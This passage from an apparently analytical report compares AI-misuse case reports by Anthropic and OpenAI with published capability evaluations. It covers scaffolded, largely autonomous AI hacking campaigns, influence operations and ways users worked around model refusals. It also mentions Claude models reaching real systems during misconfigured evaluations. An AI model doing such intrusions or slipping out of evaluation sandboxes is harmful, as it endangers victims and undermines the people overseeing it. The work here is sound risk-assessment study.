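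The second caveat is that a more autonomous attack is not necessarily more severe. Anthropic argues that autonomy cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the possible payoff much the same. Suppose one attack in 20 earns a criminal $10,000, an average of $500 per attack. If each attack takes $1,000 of labour, the criminal loses money. If agents cut the cost to $100, the attacks become profitable, and the criminal has reason to attack many more victims, including small ones that were not worth attacking before. The total harm could grow a lot without any single attack becoming more severe or technically advanced.

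The amount of data one victim loses depends heavily on how much it held. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Those totals reflect how much data the companies kept in one place, and an intruder working entirely by hand would have found the same records.

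## Comparing a case with what evaluations had shown

A case can look alarming because a model did something it had failed to do in tests, or only because nobody had tested the model on that task. To find out which, readers can compare the case with capability evaluations of the same model in four steps.

1. Fix the date of the activity and the model. The publication date is the wrong one to use, because a report may come out months later.
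2. Find the evaluations of that model that were public by then. Later tests of the same model also help to show what it could do, but not what anyone had reason to expect at the time.
3. Match the tasks. Divide the case into tasks, and look for a test of each one with a similar target, similar tools, a similar number of attempts and similar human help.
4. Classify each task as field above test, equal to test, below test or not comparable. A task is not comparable if no test resembles it, or if the report leaves out something the match depends on.

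### The models GTG-1002 could have used

Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude GTG-1002 used, so the comparison has to cover every likely one. When Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, the strongest models it offered were Opus 4.1, released in August, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May. It also still offered older models such as Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, by which time Anthropic had probably banned most of the group's accounts.

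Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each new model, which describes the model's tests. Most of the hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In the card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

| Type of challenge | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
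|---|---|---|
| Flaws in web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Weak encryption | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure programs on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Analysis of compiled programs | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Attacks across several networked machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Cybench, a public set that overlaps with the other rows | 22 of 39 | 22 of 39 |

Opus 4 solved all 11 easy web challenges but neither of the two hard ones. It was also the first Claude model to solve a network challenge without special software.

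These scores are inexact because the number of challenges is unclear. *From Scripts to Strategy*, by Irregular, the security firm that tested the models with Anthropic, lists 31 successes for Opus 4 and 25 for Sonnet 4. Those numbers match the first five rows of the table, but Irregular counts 48 challenges and the rows add up to 58. Opus 4's overall success rate was therefore either 65 or 53 percent, depending on which total is correct.

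Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges and Opus 4 solved 16, again with 30 attempts at each. But Opus 4 had earlier solved 22 of 39. Cybench has 40 challenges, so leaving out any five should have left Opus 4 with at least 17. Either the test conditions had changed or the score varied by chance, and Opus 4.1's lead of two challenges may mean very little.

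Anthropic ran only some of its hacking tests on Opus 4.1, the strongest model the spies could have used. It held no sessions with human experts and arranged no new testing by government partners, because it regarded the model as a small improvement on Opus 4. The published record therefore contained less evidence about Opus 4.1 than about the other models the spies could have used.

The evaluation closest to the campaign used three *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines where the model has to get in, find the valuable data and take it out. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on them but reports only that it generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three, without giving a success rate. It didn't test Sonnet 4 on them.

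### Classifying the campaign

| What Claude did for GTG-1002 | Closest test published by September 2025 | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Found and used a flaw in a target's systems | Web challenges, mostly solved | Roughly equal to test |
| Moved between machines inside a network | Four network challenges, of which Opus 4 solved two | Probably equal, though four is a small number |
| Took an attack from first scan to stolen data inside a custom scaffold | Cyber ranges, with no success rate | Not comparable |
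| Sorted stolen files by their value as intelligence | None | Not comparable |
| Worked on many organisations in parallel, over several days | None | Not comparable |

No row clearly shows the model exceeding its test results. The campaign was remarkable mainly for the last three rows, for which Anthropic had published either no test or no score.

Many readers reached a different conclusion because they compared the campaign with Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which appeared about two weeks after the company had detected the spies. According to the card, feedback from red teamers (experts who try to misuse a model to test it) suggested that Sonnet 4.5 "was unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* predicted that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.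 Sonnet 4.5 beat its predecessors on almost every hacking test, yet one of those predecessors had apparently just done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the testers and the spies used the models differently. On the ranges, Anthropic gave each model a command line and let it attack alone. Models got valuable data out of four ranges, but no model got any out of five others, and Anthropic took this as a sign of a "critical gap" in their ability to run an operation from start to finish. The spies used a scaffold that divided up the work, and people approved the important steps.

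That set-up would have helped with weaknesses that testers had found. Irregular saw Sonnet 4.5 list several solutions to a challenge, some correct, and then try none, because it doubted they would work or had too many options. A person who reads the list and approves one item can fix that in minutes. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reports that the Claude 4 models had trouble sticking to long plans when something unexpected got in the way. GTG-1002's scaffold would have helped with this because it kept the record of each attack outside the model and handed out one small task at a time.

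The test results and the real attacks are also more consistent than they look. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of getting valuable data out of a well-built network. If testers tried each of the five unsolved ranges five times, the model would fail all 25 trials about 7 percent of the time ($0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$). Against 30 real targets, it would succeed three times on average, which is about the "handful" that Anthropic confirmed. Five unsolved ranges are therefore some evidence against a 10 percent success rate, but they don't rule it out.

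The campaign therefore did something the tests had not measured, and there is no good evidence that it exceeded the test results on any task they covered. But it shows that the sentence about "mostly-autonomous" operations was a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a scaffold and a few minutes of supervision. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from a policy institute, notes that recent evaluations had found that models had only limited ability to attack autonomously. It recommends that testers use offensive scaffolds under realistic conditions.

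Anthropic had described a threat like this campaign in the Opus 4 card but published no number for it. In that scenario, elite attackers run many more operations in parallel, possibly with a scaffold built by experts. The scenario involved damage on the scale of an economic catastrophe, which GTG-1002 didn't come near, but the method was much the same.

### What Anthropic had predicted

The system cards contain the predictions that Anthropic mentioned when it announced the campaign. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it expected improvements to continue in later models, and added in the Sonnet 4.5 card that they might come "quite quickly". But it gave no date or score, so the campaign could hardly have proved the predictions wrong. Anthropic's surprise at the speed of progress "at scale" seems to concern how ambitiously attackers were using the models, which a capability evaluation doesn't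 measure.

The same announcement's claim that cyber capabilities had doubled in six months is based on Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025). With ten attempts at each of 37 Cybench challenges, Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9 percent, and Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, solved 76.5 percent.

This finding compares two models on one benchmark, and the success rate can't double again because it can't go above 100 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* restates it as capabilities "doubling every six months", which makes one comparison sound like a steady trend. Some of the rise also came from training, since Anthropic had assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing flaws in code.

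We can learn little about GTG-1002 from the doubling, because the higher score belongs to a model the spies probably didn't have. Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt at each challenge than Opus 4.1 did with ten, so a large part of the improvement came after the models on sale during the campaign.

### How tests miss what attackers find

The simplest reason an evaluation can miss an ability that later appears in a case is that testers made too few attempts. An outcome with a 1 percent chance per attempt will probably not appear in ten independent attempts, but it is almost certain to appear in 1,000 ($1-0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$). A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. A model that succeeds 9.5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing 30 times in a row, and a model that succeeds 45 percent of the time has about the same chance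 of failing five times in a row.

Repeated attempts greatly improved Sonnet 4.5's results in Anthropic's own tests on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models look for flaws in real open-source software. With one attempt per project and a $2 spending limit, the model reproduced 28.9 percent of known flaws. With 30 attempts and no spending limit, it reproduced 66.7 percent, at a cost of about $45 per project. The share of projects in which it found a previously unknown flaw rose from 5 percent to over 33 percent.

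If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a new flaw, 30 attempts per project would have found new flaws in 79 percent of projects. The actual figure is less than half that. Some projects probably contain flaws that the model finds easily, while in others it fails the same way every time.

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with the students, had Claude propose more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. By October 2025, Anthropic had published evidence that Claude could find previously unknown flaws in a third of the projects it examined, so the group's output shows no more capability than the tests had. The comparison is rough because the group studied commercial security products and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the group's discoveries were real.

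Short budgets and weak scaffolds can hide as much of a model's ability as too few attempts can. Anthropic got a better CyberGym score from Sonnet 4 than the benchmark's creators had, and attributed this to its scaffold and looser limits. The creators had stopped the model after 100 rounds and restricted the length of its answers. Anthropic gave it a much longer context and, when that filled up, let it summarise its progress and continue, up to ten times. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, published while it was dealing with GTG-1002, the company warned that looser limits, better scaffolds and repeated trials together might amount to a "sizable overhang" of ability that existing evaluations didn't capture.

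A scaffold can also suit one model better than another. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored lower than the older Sonnet 3.7 (0.355 and 0.365 against 0.440). Anthropic was still looking for the cause, but suspected that it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older model. An attacker who uses only one model has good reason to tune the scaffold for that model.

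A model can also score lower because it refuses tasks it could have done. Anthropic watched for this in the Claude 4 tests and found no effect on performance, so refusals don't explain the gap between those tests and GTG-1002.

Most challenges test one skill at a time and end when the model finds the hidden text, so they leave out work such as sorting stolen files or handing an operation over to a colleague. Once a model solves every challenge in a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both solved all 35 Cybench challenges at the first attempt. Their Cybench results therefore don't show which of the two an attacker would prefer.

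### How tests flatter a model

Every challenge has a solution, and the model works from that premise. A real network may have no usable weakness, and an attacker can spend days finding that out. CyberGym also gives the model a description of each known flaw, whereas a real attacker would have to find the flaw without help.

Failed attempts also matter less in a test than in a real attack. Thirty attempts at a practice server only use some computing time, but thirty clumsy attempts at a bank may alert its security team. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4 card that real systems run more complex software, get frequent updates and resist repeated intrusions. It adds that a model that scores well over many attempts may not help novices, who need it to work reliably without their input. Opus 4's success on 12 of 15 web challenges therefore doesn't mean that it could break into the same share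 of real websites.

Some tests do include opposition. Irregular's challenges cover evading security controls and monitoring. Anthropic has also entered Claude in hacking competitions, including some in which teams defend vulnerable networks against live attackers. The latter mostly measure defence, but the model does face opponents who react.

A long attack is harder than a set of separate challenges with the same average difficulty. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a cyber range with a 32-step attack. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of completing each step would finish the whole attack in only 19 percent of attempts, while a model with a 99 percent chance would finish it in 72 percent. The two models would have similar scores on single steps, but the second would finish the attack almost four times as often.

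### Controlled evidence on scaffolds

*On the feasibility of using LLMs to autonomously execute multi-host network attacks* (Singer et al., 2025) compared models with and without a software layer called Incalmo. Normally a model has to write every command itself, and one wrong detail can ruin an attack. With Incalmo, the model names a broader task, such as scanning a network, and the software works out the commands. Models mostly failed on the researchers' simulated networks when they wrote their own commands, but succeeded on most of them with Incalmo.

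The experiment used models that are now old, but it explains a problem with Anthropic's tests in 2025. Anthropic tested its models on ranges that came from this research, done by Singer's team at Carnegie Mellon University. In May 2025 Anthropic tested Opus 4 with the Incalmo software. By September it had stopped using Incalmo because its models had improved, and it tested Sonnet 4.5 with an ordinary command line.

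Anthropic reasonably concluded from the result that better models need less specialised help. For example, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in a 30-machine network where no earlier model had. But Anthropic removed the scaffold from its most realistic test in the same month that it caught a group of spies using one. Readers could therefore learn nothing from the five unsolved ranges about an attacker who had a good scaffold.

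Newer models need even less help. The UK institute, AISI, writes that the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before it tested Mythos Preview in 2026. In those tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and autonomously found and exploited flaws, work that would have taken human professionals days. AISI had explicitly told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. These conditions were favourable, so the result doesn't show that the model would get into a defended company.

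The institute also tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to CyberScoop, in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models complete 80 percent of the time was doubling about every eight months. Early in 2026 it revised this to about five months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. An evaluation can therefore be out of date within a few months, which matters for the second step of the comparison. A case from the summer of 2026 isn't surprising merely because it exceeds a score from the previous autumn.

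### Turning a case into a test

When no existing test is comparable to a case, testers can build one from the case itself. Such tests had become more urgent by September 2026, because Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor the company investigated.

Testers begin by rebuilding the scaffold, including its division of tasks, standard tools and saved files. They also have to reproduce the human operator's role, because a test with no human approvals would be harder than the real operation. If the operator is an expert, though, the test would measure the expert's skill instead of the model's. A fixed rule, such as always approving the model's first recommendation, keeps the human contribution small and the same in every run.

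Next they replace the victim with a replica network, preferably one with monitoring and a defender who can shut the attack down. The replica has to be sealed off from real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured security evaluations.

Then they vary the model while keeping everything else the same, and also run each model without the scaffold. These comparisons, which misuse cases lack, help show how much the model and the scaffold each contributed.

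Finally, testers measure success over many runs. If the true success rate is about 15 percent, they need roughly 50 runs to estimate it to within ten percentage points, while five runs would leave a margin of about 30 points. Testing three models, each with and without the scaffold, would need 300 runs. That is expensive when attacks last hours, but the runs would also provide figures that no misuse report on GTG-1002 has given, such as how often the model invented a password and how long it worked between approvals.

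A rebuilt case can't reproduce everything. The designers of a replica plant its weaknesses deliberately and may choose ones that are too easy. Outsiders also can't copy GTG-1002's scaffold exactly from a published description. The developer could copy it more closely, because its logs contain the tasks that the scaffold sent to the model. It would be sensible to publish the results but keep the scaffold private, because a working copy would help criminals as much as testers.

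### Whether cases have changed evaluations

Misuse cases have clearly influenced Anthropic's judgement of risk. In October 2025 it declared an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. Its reasons included two of its own cases, the GTG-2002 extortion campaign and the attacks on Vietnamese telecommunications companies. It concluded that defenders needed better tools soon, and trained Sonnet 4.5 accordingly. It also argued for running evaluations many times, because this better reflects how a motivated attacker behaves.

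Most of the specific changes since then have been to safeguards. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers and drew on the attack pattern in shaping its policies on cyber harm. Guru and colleagues report that their study of banned accounts led to new signals for detecting attacks in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Anthropic has also begun to block some requests to its most capable models in real time, such as requests for ransomware. These changes make misuse harder but don't measure how capable the next model is.

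The evidence for changes to the tests themselves is weaker. In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes tests in which people misuse coding agents and in which a model runs an influence operation autonomously. Both kinds of misuse appear in its threat-intelligence reports, which may have prompted the tests. But Anthropic classes them as tests of safety, and a model that refuses every malicious request in such a test may still be able to carry out the same task for someone who tricks it.

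In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, set no threshold for hacking. Anthropic tracked hacking capabilities and made an overall judgement for each model. A case like GTG-1002 could therefore make the company more worried, but it couldn't show that a model had crossed a threshold in the policy.

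## Reading a finding that the model added nothing new

OpenAI has usually concluded that its models gave the people who misused them little they did not already have. This is a *null finding*, meaning that investigators looked for an effect and did not see one. It concerns what those particular users gained but is easy to mistake for a finding about what the models can do.

### OpenAI's conclusion from 2024 to 2026

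In February 2024 OpenAI concluded that its models gave state-linked hackers only limited, incremental help, citing its own earlier testing. The conclusion therefore had some support besides the logs of the hackers' use. But it concerned GPT-4, and both the logs and the tests became less informative about what OpenAI's models could do as newer ones came out.

OpenAI's first report on influence operations followed in May 2024. Ben Nimmo, one of the company's investigators, said then that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better. According to Michigan Public (2024), he added that it didn't solve their main problem of getting the material in front of people credibly. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), published that October, counted more than 20 disrupted operations since January and described its analysis as a "snapshot" of what the company understood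 at the time.

The best-known wording comes from OpenAI, which wrote in October 2025 that in its hacking cases it had found "no evidence of new tactics" and no evidence that its models had provided "novel offensive capabilities". It said most of the scam activity consisted of "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks, rather than creating new playbooks built around AI".

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI shifted its emphasis to what makes an operation succeed. It noted that misusers combine AI with ordinary tools and other models, and concluded that AI-generated content "does not appear to have been the decisive factor". OpenAI didn't return to the question of offensive capabilities in the report's summary.

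The reports since then have added more evidence about the effects of misuse than about what the models can do. In October 2026 OpenAI gave two influence operations its highest impact ratings so far. In June 2026 it described one apparently novel tactic, in which Chinese operators posed as immigrants in America and urged a YouTuber to have a former Chinese police officer criticise the United States, but people seem to have devised the tactic and used the model to write the messages. None of the reports after February 2026 concerns hacking, so the October 2025 statement, now a year old, appears to be the latest in the series on that subject.

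### Four cases behind the conclusion

OpenAI's October 2025 case "Phish and Scripts" involved Chinese-speaking users whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think-tanks. They asked ChatGPT for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up access, and for help with malware. The model wrote short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese that claimed to come from invented academics and conference organisers. It also wrote and repaired code for controlling infected computers over an encrypted connection. OpenAI says its models consistently refused outright malicious requests in its hacking cases, but it lists no specific refusal in this one.

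OpenAI judged these users technically competent but unsophisticated. They discussed fine points of encryption but protected their traffic with one unchanging key. The benefits OpenAI saw were probably fewer language errors, faster routine coding and quicker fixes. It reports no victims, so readers don't know whether the better emails fooled more people.

The group overlaps with UTA0388, the hackers Volexity had inferred were using language models, based on their attacks. At least one email address had been used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. OpenAI's logs therefore support Volexity's inference. They also help explain how such operations give themselves away, since the users left implausible contact details in the signatures of emails that ChatGPT had drafted.

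The Cambodian network that OpenAI called "Date Bait" ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scammers asked ChatGPT for advertisements, a logo and pictures of a receptionist. They also used one of OpenAI's models to run a chatbot, which flirted with anyone who clicked on an advertisement and sent him to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of "tasks". The model also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and produced daily reports listing how much the scammers hoped to extract from each victim at the end. OpenAI does not describe its models refusing any of these requests.

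OpenAI thinks the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' inputs suggest it took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The published sums are also worth checking. OpenAI converts one demand, for 20.5 million rupiah, to $12,000, but at about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it was about $1,200.

In OpenAI's February 2025 case "Peer Review", Chinese users had ChatGPT debug a social media monitoring tool that they claimed was for the Chinese security forces. In October 2025 OpenAI described two similar projects. ChatGPT helped one user with promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms. It helped another with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government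 body had used either system.

Such users typically asked for help designing or promoting a tool, not for help with the monitoring itself, so these cases don't show whether the model would have refused to do the monitoring or how well it could have done it. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that someone had asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system to watch "key persons" online. The model gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. This could be because of a safeguard, a vague question or a limit of the model, and OpenAI doesn't say which.

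In the last case, ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister and later edited status reports for the same user. OpenAI linked the account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The status reports described "cyber special operations" by at least hundreds of staff with thousands of fake accounts. Their tactics included abusive complaints against dissidents' accounts, forged documents and the impersonation of American officials. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics. The operations used AI models, especially Chinese ones, that ran on the group's own machines, so ChatGPT's small role doesn't show that AI's overall role was small.

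### Four meanings of "nothing new"

A claim that a model added nothing new can mean that the attackers used no new technique, that the model allowed no new type of actor to take part, that it made the operation no larger, or that it did not increase the operation's effect. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

| Case | New technique | New type of actor | Greater scale | Greater effect |
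|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phish and Scripts | None found | No, an established hacking group | Probably faster work in more languages, but no figures | Unknown |
| Date Bait | An old scam with an unusual mix of chatbot and human staff | No, organised scammers | Plausible, but no figures for the same scam without AI | Large sums claimed, none verified |
| Peer Review | None reported | No, apparently developers working for the state | Only if someone used the tool | No confirmed use |
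| Cyber special operations | Many tactics, none credited to ChatGPT | No, people linked to the police | Very large, mostly through staff and other models | Some matching activity online, but no measured result |

OpenAI's conclusion is well supported only for technique, because investigators can compare the code a model wrote with published methods. The logs seldom contain enough to measure effect, and measuring scale would require knowing how much the same people did before they had AI. OpenAI doesn't deny that AI increased scale, and writes that the scam networks it banned in 2025 primarily used AI as "a scaling and efficiency tool".

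The conclusion is also weaker evidence about new types of actor than it sounds, because OpenAI's standard is what the actor could have obtained from public resources. In the case of the Russian-speaking malware developer, it found no capabilities that the group "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". But people can't always use public information without help. Most people can't prepare a tax return that includes foreign income, for example, even though the rules are public. By OpenAI's standard, even the British ransomware seller who apparently couldn't write encryption code alone would have gained nothing new from Claude, since textbooks describe encryption methods.

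OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its account of a Chinese influence operation it calls "Nine—emdash Line". The operators used ChatGPT to look for niche forums and common Tibetan names, and got results much like those of a search engine. OpenAI concluded that AI gave them greater convenience "but not necessarily a greater capability". That is reasonable for a few searches, but someone who needs thousands may not be able to do the work without that convenience.

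### How Anthropic can claim both familiar methods and large uplift

In September 2026 Anthropic said that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on "some entirely novel technique that defenders have never seen", a statement OpenAI might also have made. The operations used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing. Anthropic still claims large uplift because it defines uplift by speed, scale and depth, none of which requires a new technique.

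Suppose a familiar kind of break-in takes a skilled person 40 hours, and agents can do it in three. One operator can then attack 13 organisations in the time that one used to take, and more if the agents work in parallel. A defender who examines any of these attacks will find nothing unusual in it, yet the attacker has gained a great deal. So have operators who could never have paid for 40 hours of skilled work. Anthropic describes this as a change in the economics of attacks.

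This shows that the two claims are compatible, but not that the uplift was as large as Anthropic thinks, because it is still unclear what most of the actors could do without Claude.

The word "entirely" also matters, because an old technique can uncover a new flaw. One of Anthropic's cases involved a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and another produced possible zero-days. Attackers have long searched for unknown flaws, but each flaw is new to the people who have to fix it. If Claude found the WordPress flaw, the hacktivist received something that no public source contained. That would count as novel by OpenAI's standard of public availability, though Anthropic could still say that the method of attack was familiar.

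### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

Influence operations make it easier to separate capability from effect, because investigators rate the effect on a common scale. Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It has six categories:

- **One:** the material stays within one community on one platform.
- **Two:** it appears on several platforms without reaching real communities there, or spreads between communities on only one.
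- **Three:** it reaches real communities on several platforms.
- **Four:** it leaves social media for the press, radio or television.
- **Five:** politicians, celebrities or other prominent people take it up.
- **Six:** it leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

The scale measures how far material travels. It doesn't measure how well someone wrote it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

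Claude's writing in Anthropic's case GTG-54002 would look impressive in a test of writing ability. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Claude wrote and rewrote political news for about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms, and the network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude could turn the same source story into a left-wing article for one audience and a right-wing one for another. Software called the model with fixed instructions for length, layout and links, which let the network publish automatically. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the articles, and more than 250 others commented. Hardly any real readers responded, and Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two.

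GTG-04001, the Russian-speaking man in Bangui, asked for less demanding writing and reached Category Four. Claude turned his talking points into scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner group had created and funded in 2017. It also drafted employment contracts and wrote partly political criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The operators did the scoring themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep or fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the man kept it under a neutral name. When he asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

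The man reached listeners every day because he had a radio station. Better prose from Claude would not have helped the French agency as much as a station would have. But the agency's operation might have grown if Anthropic had not closed it before it could build an audience, so the low rating is weak evidence that such a network must fail.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from "Fish Food", a Russian operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report. Some social media posts that ChatGPT wrote in the same batch received tens of thousands of views, while others received almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference was mostly due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

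OpenAI's ratings of influence operations have risen without a clear change in what the model contributed. None of the five operations in its May 2024 report scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank* reports that OpenAI put the supposed expert institute from August 2026 at the lower end of Category Three. ChatGPT wrote posts and comments that sent readers to the institute's website, but much of the institute's apparent authority came from copied academic work.

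The Russian operation of October 2026, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", reached Category Five. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In those reports, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report one such event. The story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring anyone who professed support for Bandera. The deception required knowledge of Polish and Ukrainian history and a convincing approach to a school, and a language model from 2024 could have written nearly all of the text it needed.

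The Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed the same day used the model for more of the work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that the operation placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium outlets under the names of at least seven invented journalists. ChatGPT helped polish the articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four, although many of the stories attracted few comments. Editors accepted the articles, which is some evidence of competent writing, but the articles may have persuaded very few people.

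The ratings can be wrong. In October 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had added material through technical flaws in the sites. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two. Dark Clark's operators also exaggerated. CNA reports that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence of the campaigns they described, and could not corroborate all of them.

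### Why the two companies' pictures differ

OpenAI's October 2025 finding and Anthropic's espionage report a month later differ largely because OpenAI assessed whether its models added anything new, while Anthropic assessed how much of the work its model did. The influence cases support this explanation, since the two companies reach similar conclusions when they study the same kind of operation and use the same scale. Anthropic says that most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media. Nimmo made much the same point about distribution in 2024.

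Some difference remains in the hacking cases. All three of OpenAI's October 2025 hacking cases involved ChatGPT accounts, while Anthropic's main cases involved agents. OpenAI also sells a coding agent, Codex, so the difference probably reflects which products the published cases involved more than any difference between the companies' models.

Timing explains little of the difference between the two companies' 2025 findings, because Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign before OpenAI published its conclusion. Timing matters much more in comparing OpenAI's October 2025 conclusion with Anthropic's September 2026 cases. Models improved quickly in between, and OpenAI's later reports contain no comparable hacking cases that would show whether its conclusion still holds.

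The user bases differ as well. ChatGPT serves a vast general public, which will include many people committing ordinary fraud. OpenAI says people use it millions of times a month to help identify scams. But some people misuse more than one service. OpenAI found that an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to the actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier under the name "A2Z". The users in the "Phish and Scripts" case were also researching how to automate their work with DeepSeek. So a difference in customers is a weak explanation for why skilled hackers would appear on one service and not the other.

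Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases. That selection could explain why its hacking cases are more dramatic than OpenAI's, but not why agents and chatbots leave such different evidence.

### What a null finding can support

A null finding is informative only if the investigators would probably have noticed the thing they did not find. OpenAI published three hacking cases in October 2025. Suppose that one hacking operation in five had gained a novel capability from its models, and that the three cases were a random sample. The chance that none of the three would include such a gain is

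$$(1-0.2)^3 = 0.512$$

or about 51 percent. If investigators recognised only half of such gains, the chance of finding none would rise to about 73 percent ($0.9^3$). OpenAI's earlier null findings add some evidence, but they concern older models.

Refusals limit the finding further. When a model refuses to write an exploit, the log shows that the user did not get one from it, but not whether the model could have written one. OpenAI's statement that its models added no novel capabilities therefore describes the models with their safeguards working. It is encouraging evidence about the service, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone got around the safeguards.

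An early ban also makes a model's effects harder to judge. If a developer closes an account while its owner is still building a network of websites, the sites' lack of readers is partly due to the ban. And when actors use several models, a null finding covers only the model whose logs the investigators have.

Many users also ask for nothing difficult. OpenAI found a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used its models to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. Such requests would not reveal new hacking abilities in any model, however capable. The case shows what the criminals wanted, which may be the most reliable thing to learn from a null finding.

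A finding that the model added nothing new deserves more weight when a competent user asks for difficult help and the AI developer can read the answers. Among OpenAI's cases, the Russian-speaking malware developer's comes closest to meeting these conditions. Many of his prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, and he worked on the same code over many conversations. OpenAI could compare that code with public methods, so its conclusion that he gained no novel capabilities is fairly well supported for the help he received.

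The same case is also evidence of capability. OpenAI says the developer used ChatGPT to generate and refine working code for stealing browser passwords and running programs unnoticed. That sets a lower bound on what the model could do in 2025, even though public sources described the methods. A test with the refusals switched off would be needed to measure how much more it could have written.

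## Reading totals and trends across many cases

OpenAI's October 2025 conclusion about hacking came from three cases, too few to show what most hackers use models for or whether that is changing. Guru and colleagues studied the largest published collection of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts for hacking in that year, but chose these because it had enough detail to show which attack methods each user had worked on.

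For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity and matched the methods in the summary to ATT&CK, MITRE's public database of attack techniques (MITRE, 2026). ATT&CK gives each *technique*, such as writing malware, a number and groups techniques by *tactic*, the aim they serve, such as avoiding detection.

The matching produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques, or about 17 per account. The median account had 16 different techniques, so an observation is probably one technique matched to one account, however often the user tried it, rather than one attack. If so, a user who scanned one server added as much to the total as a user who scanned 10,000.

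### How the risk score works

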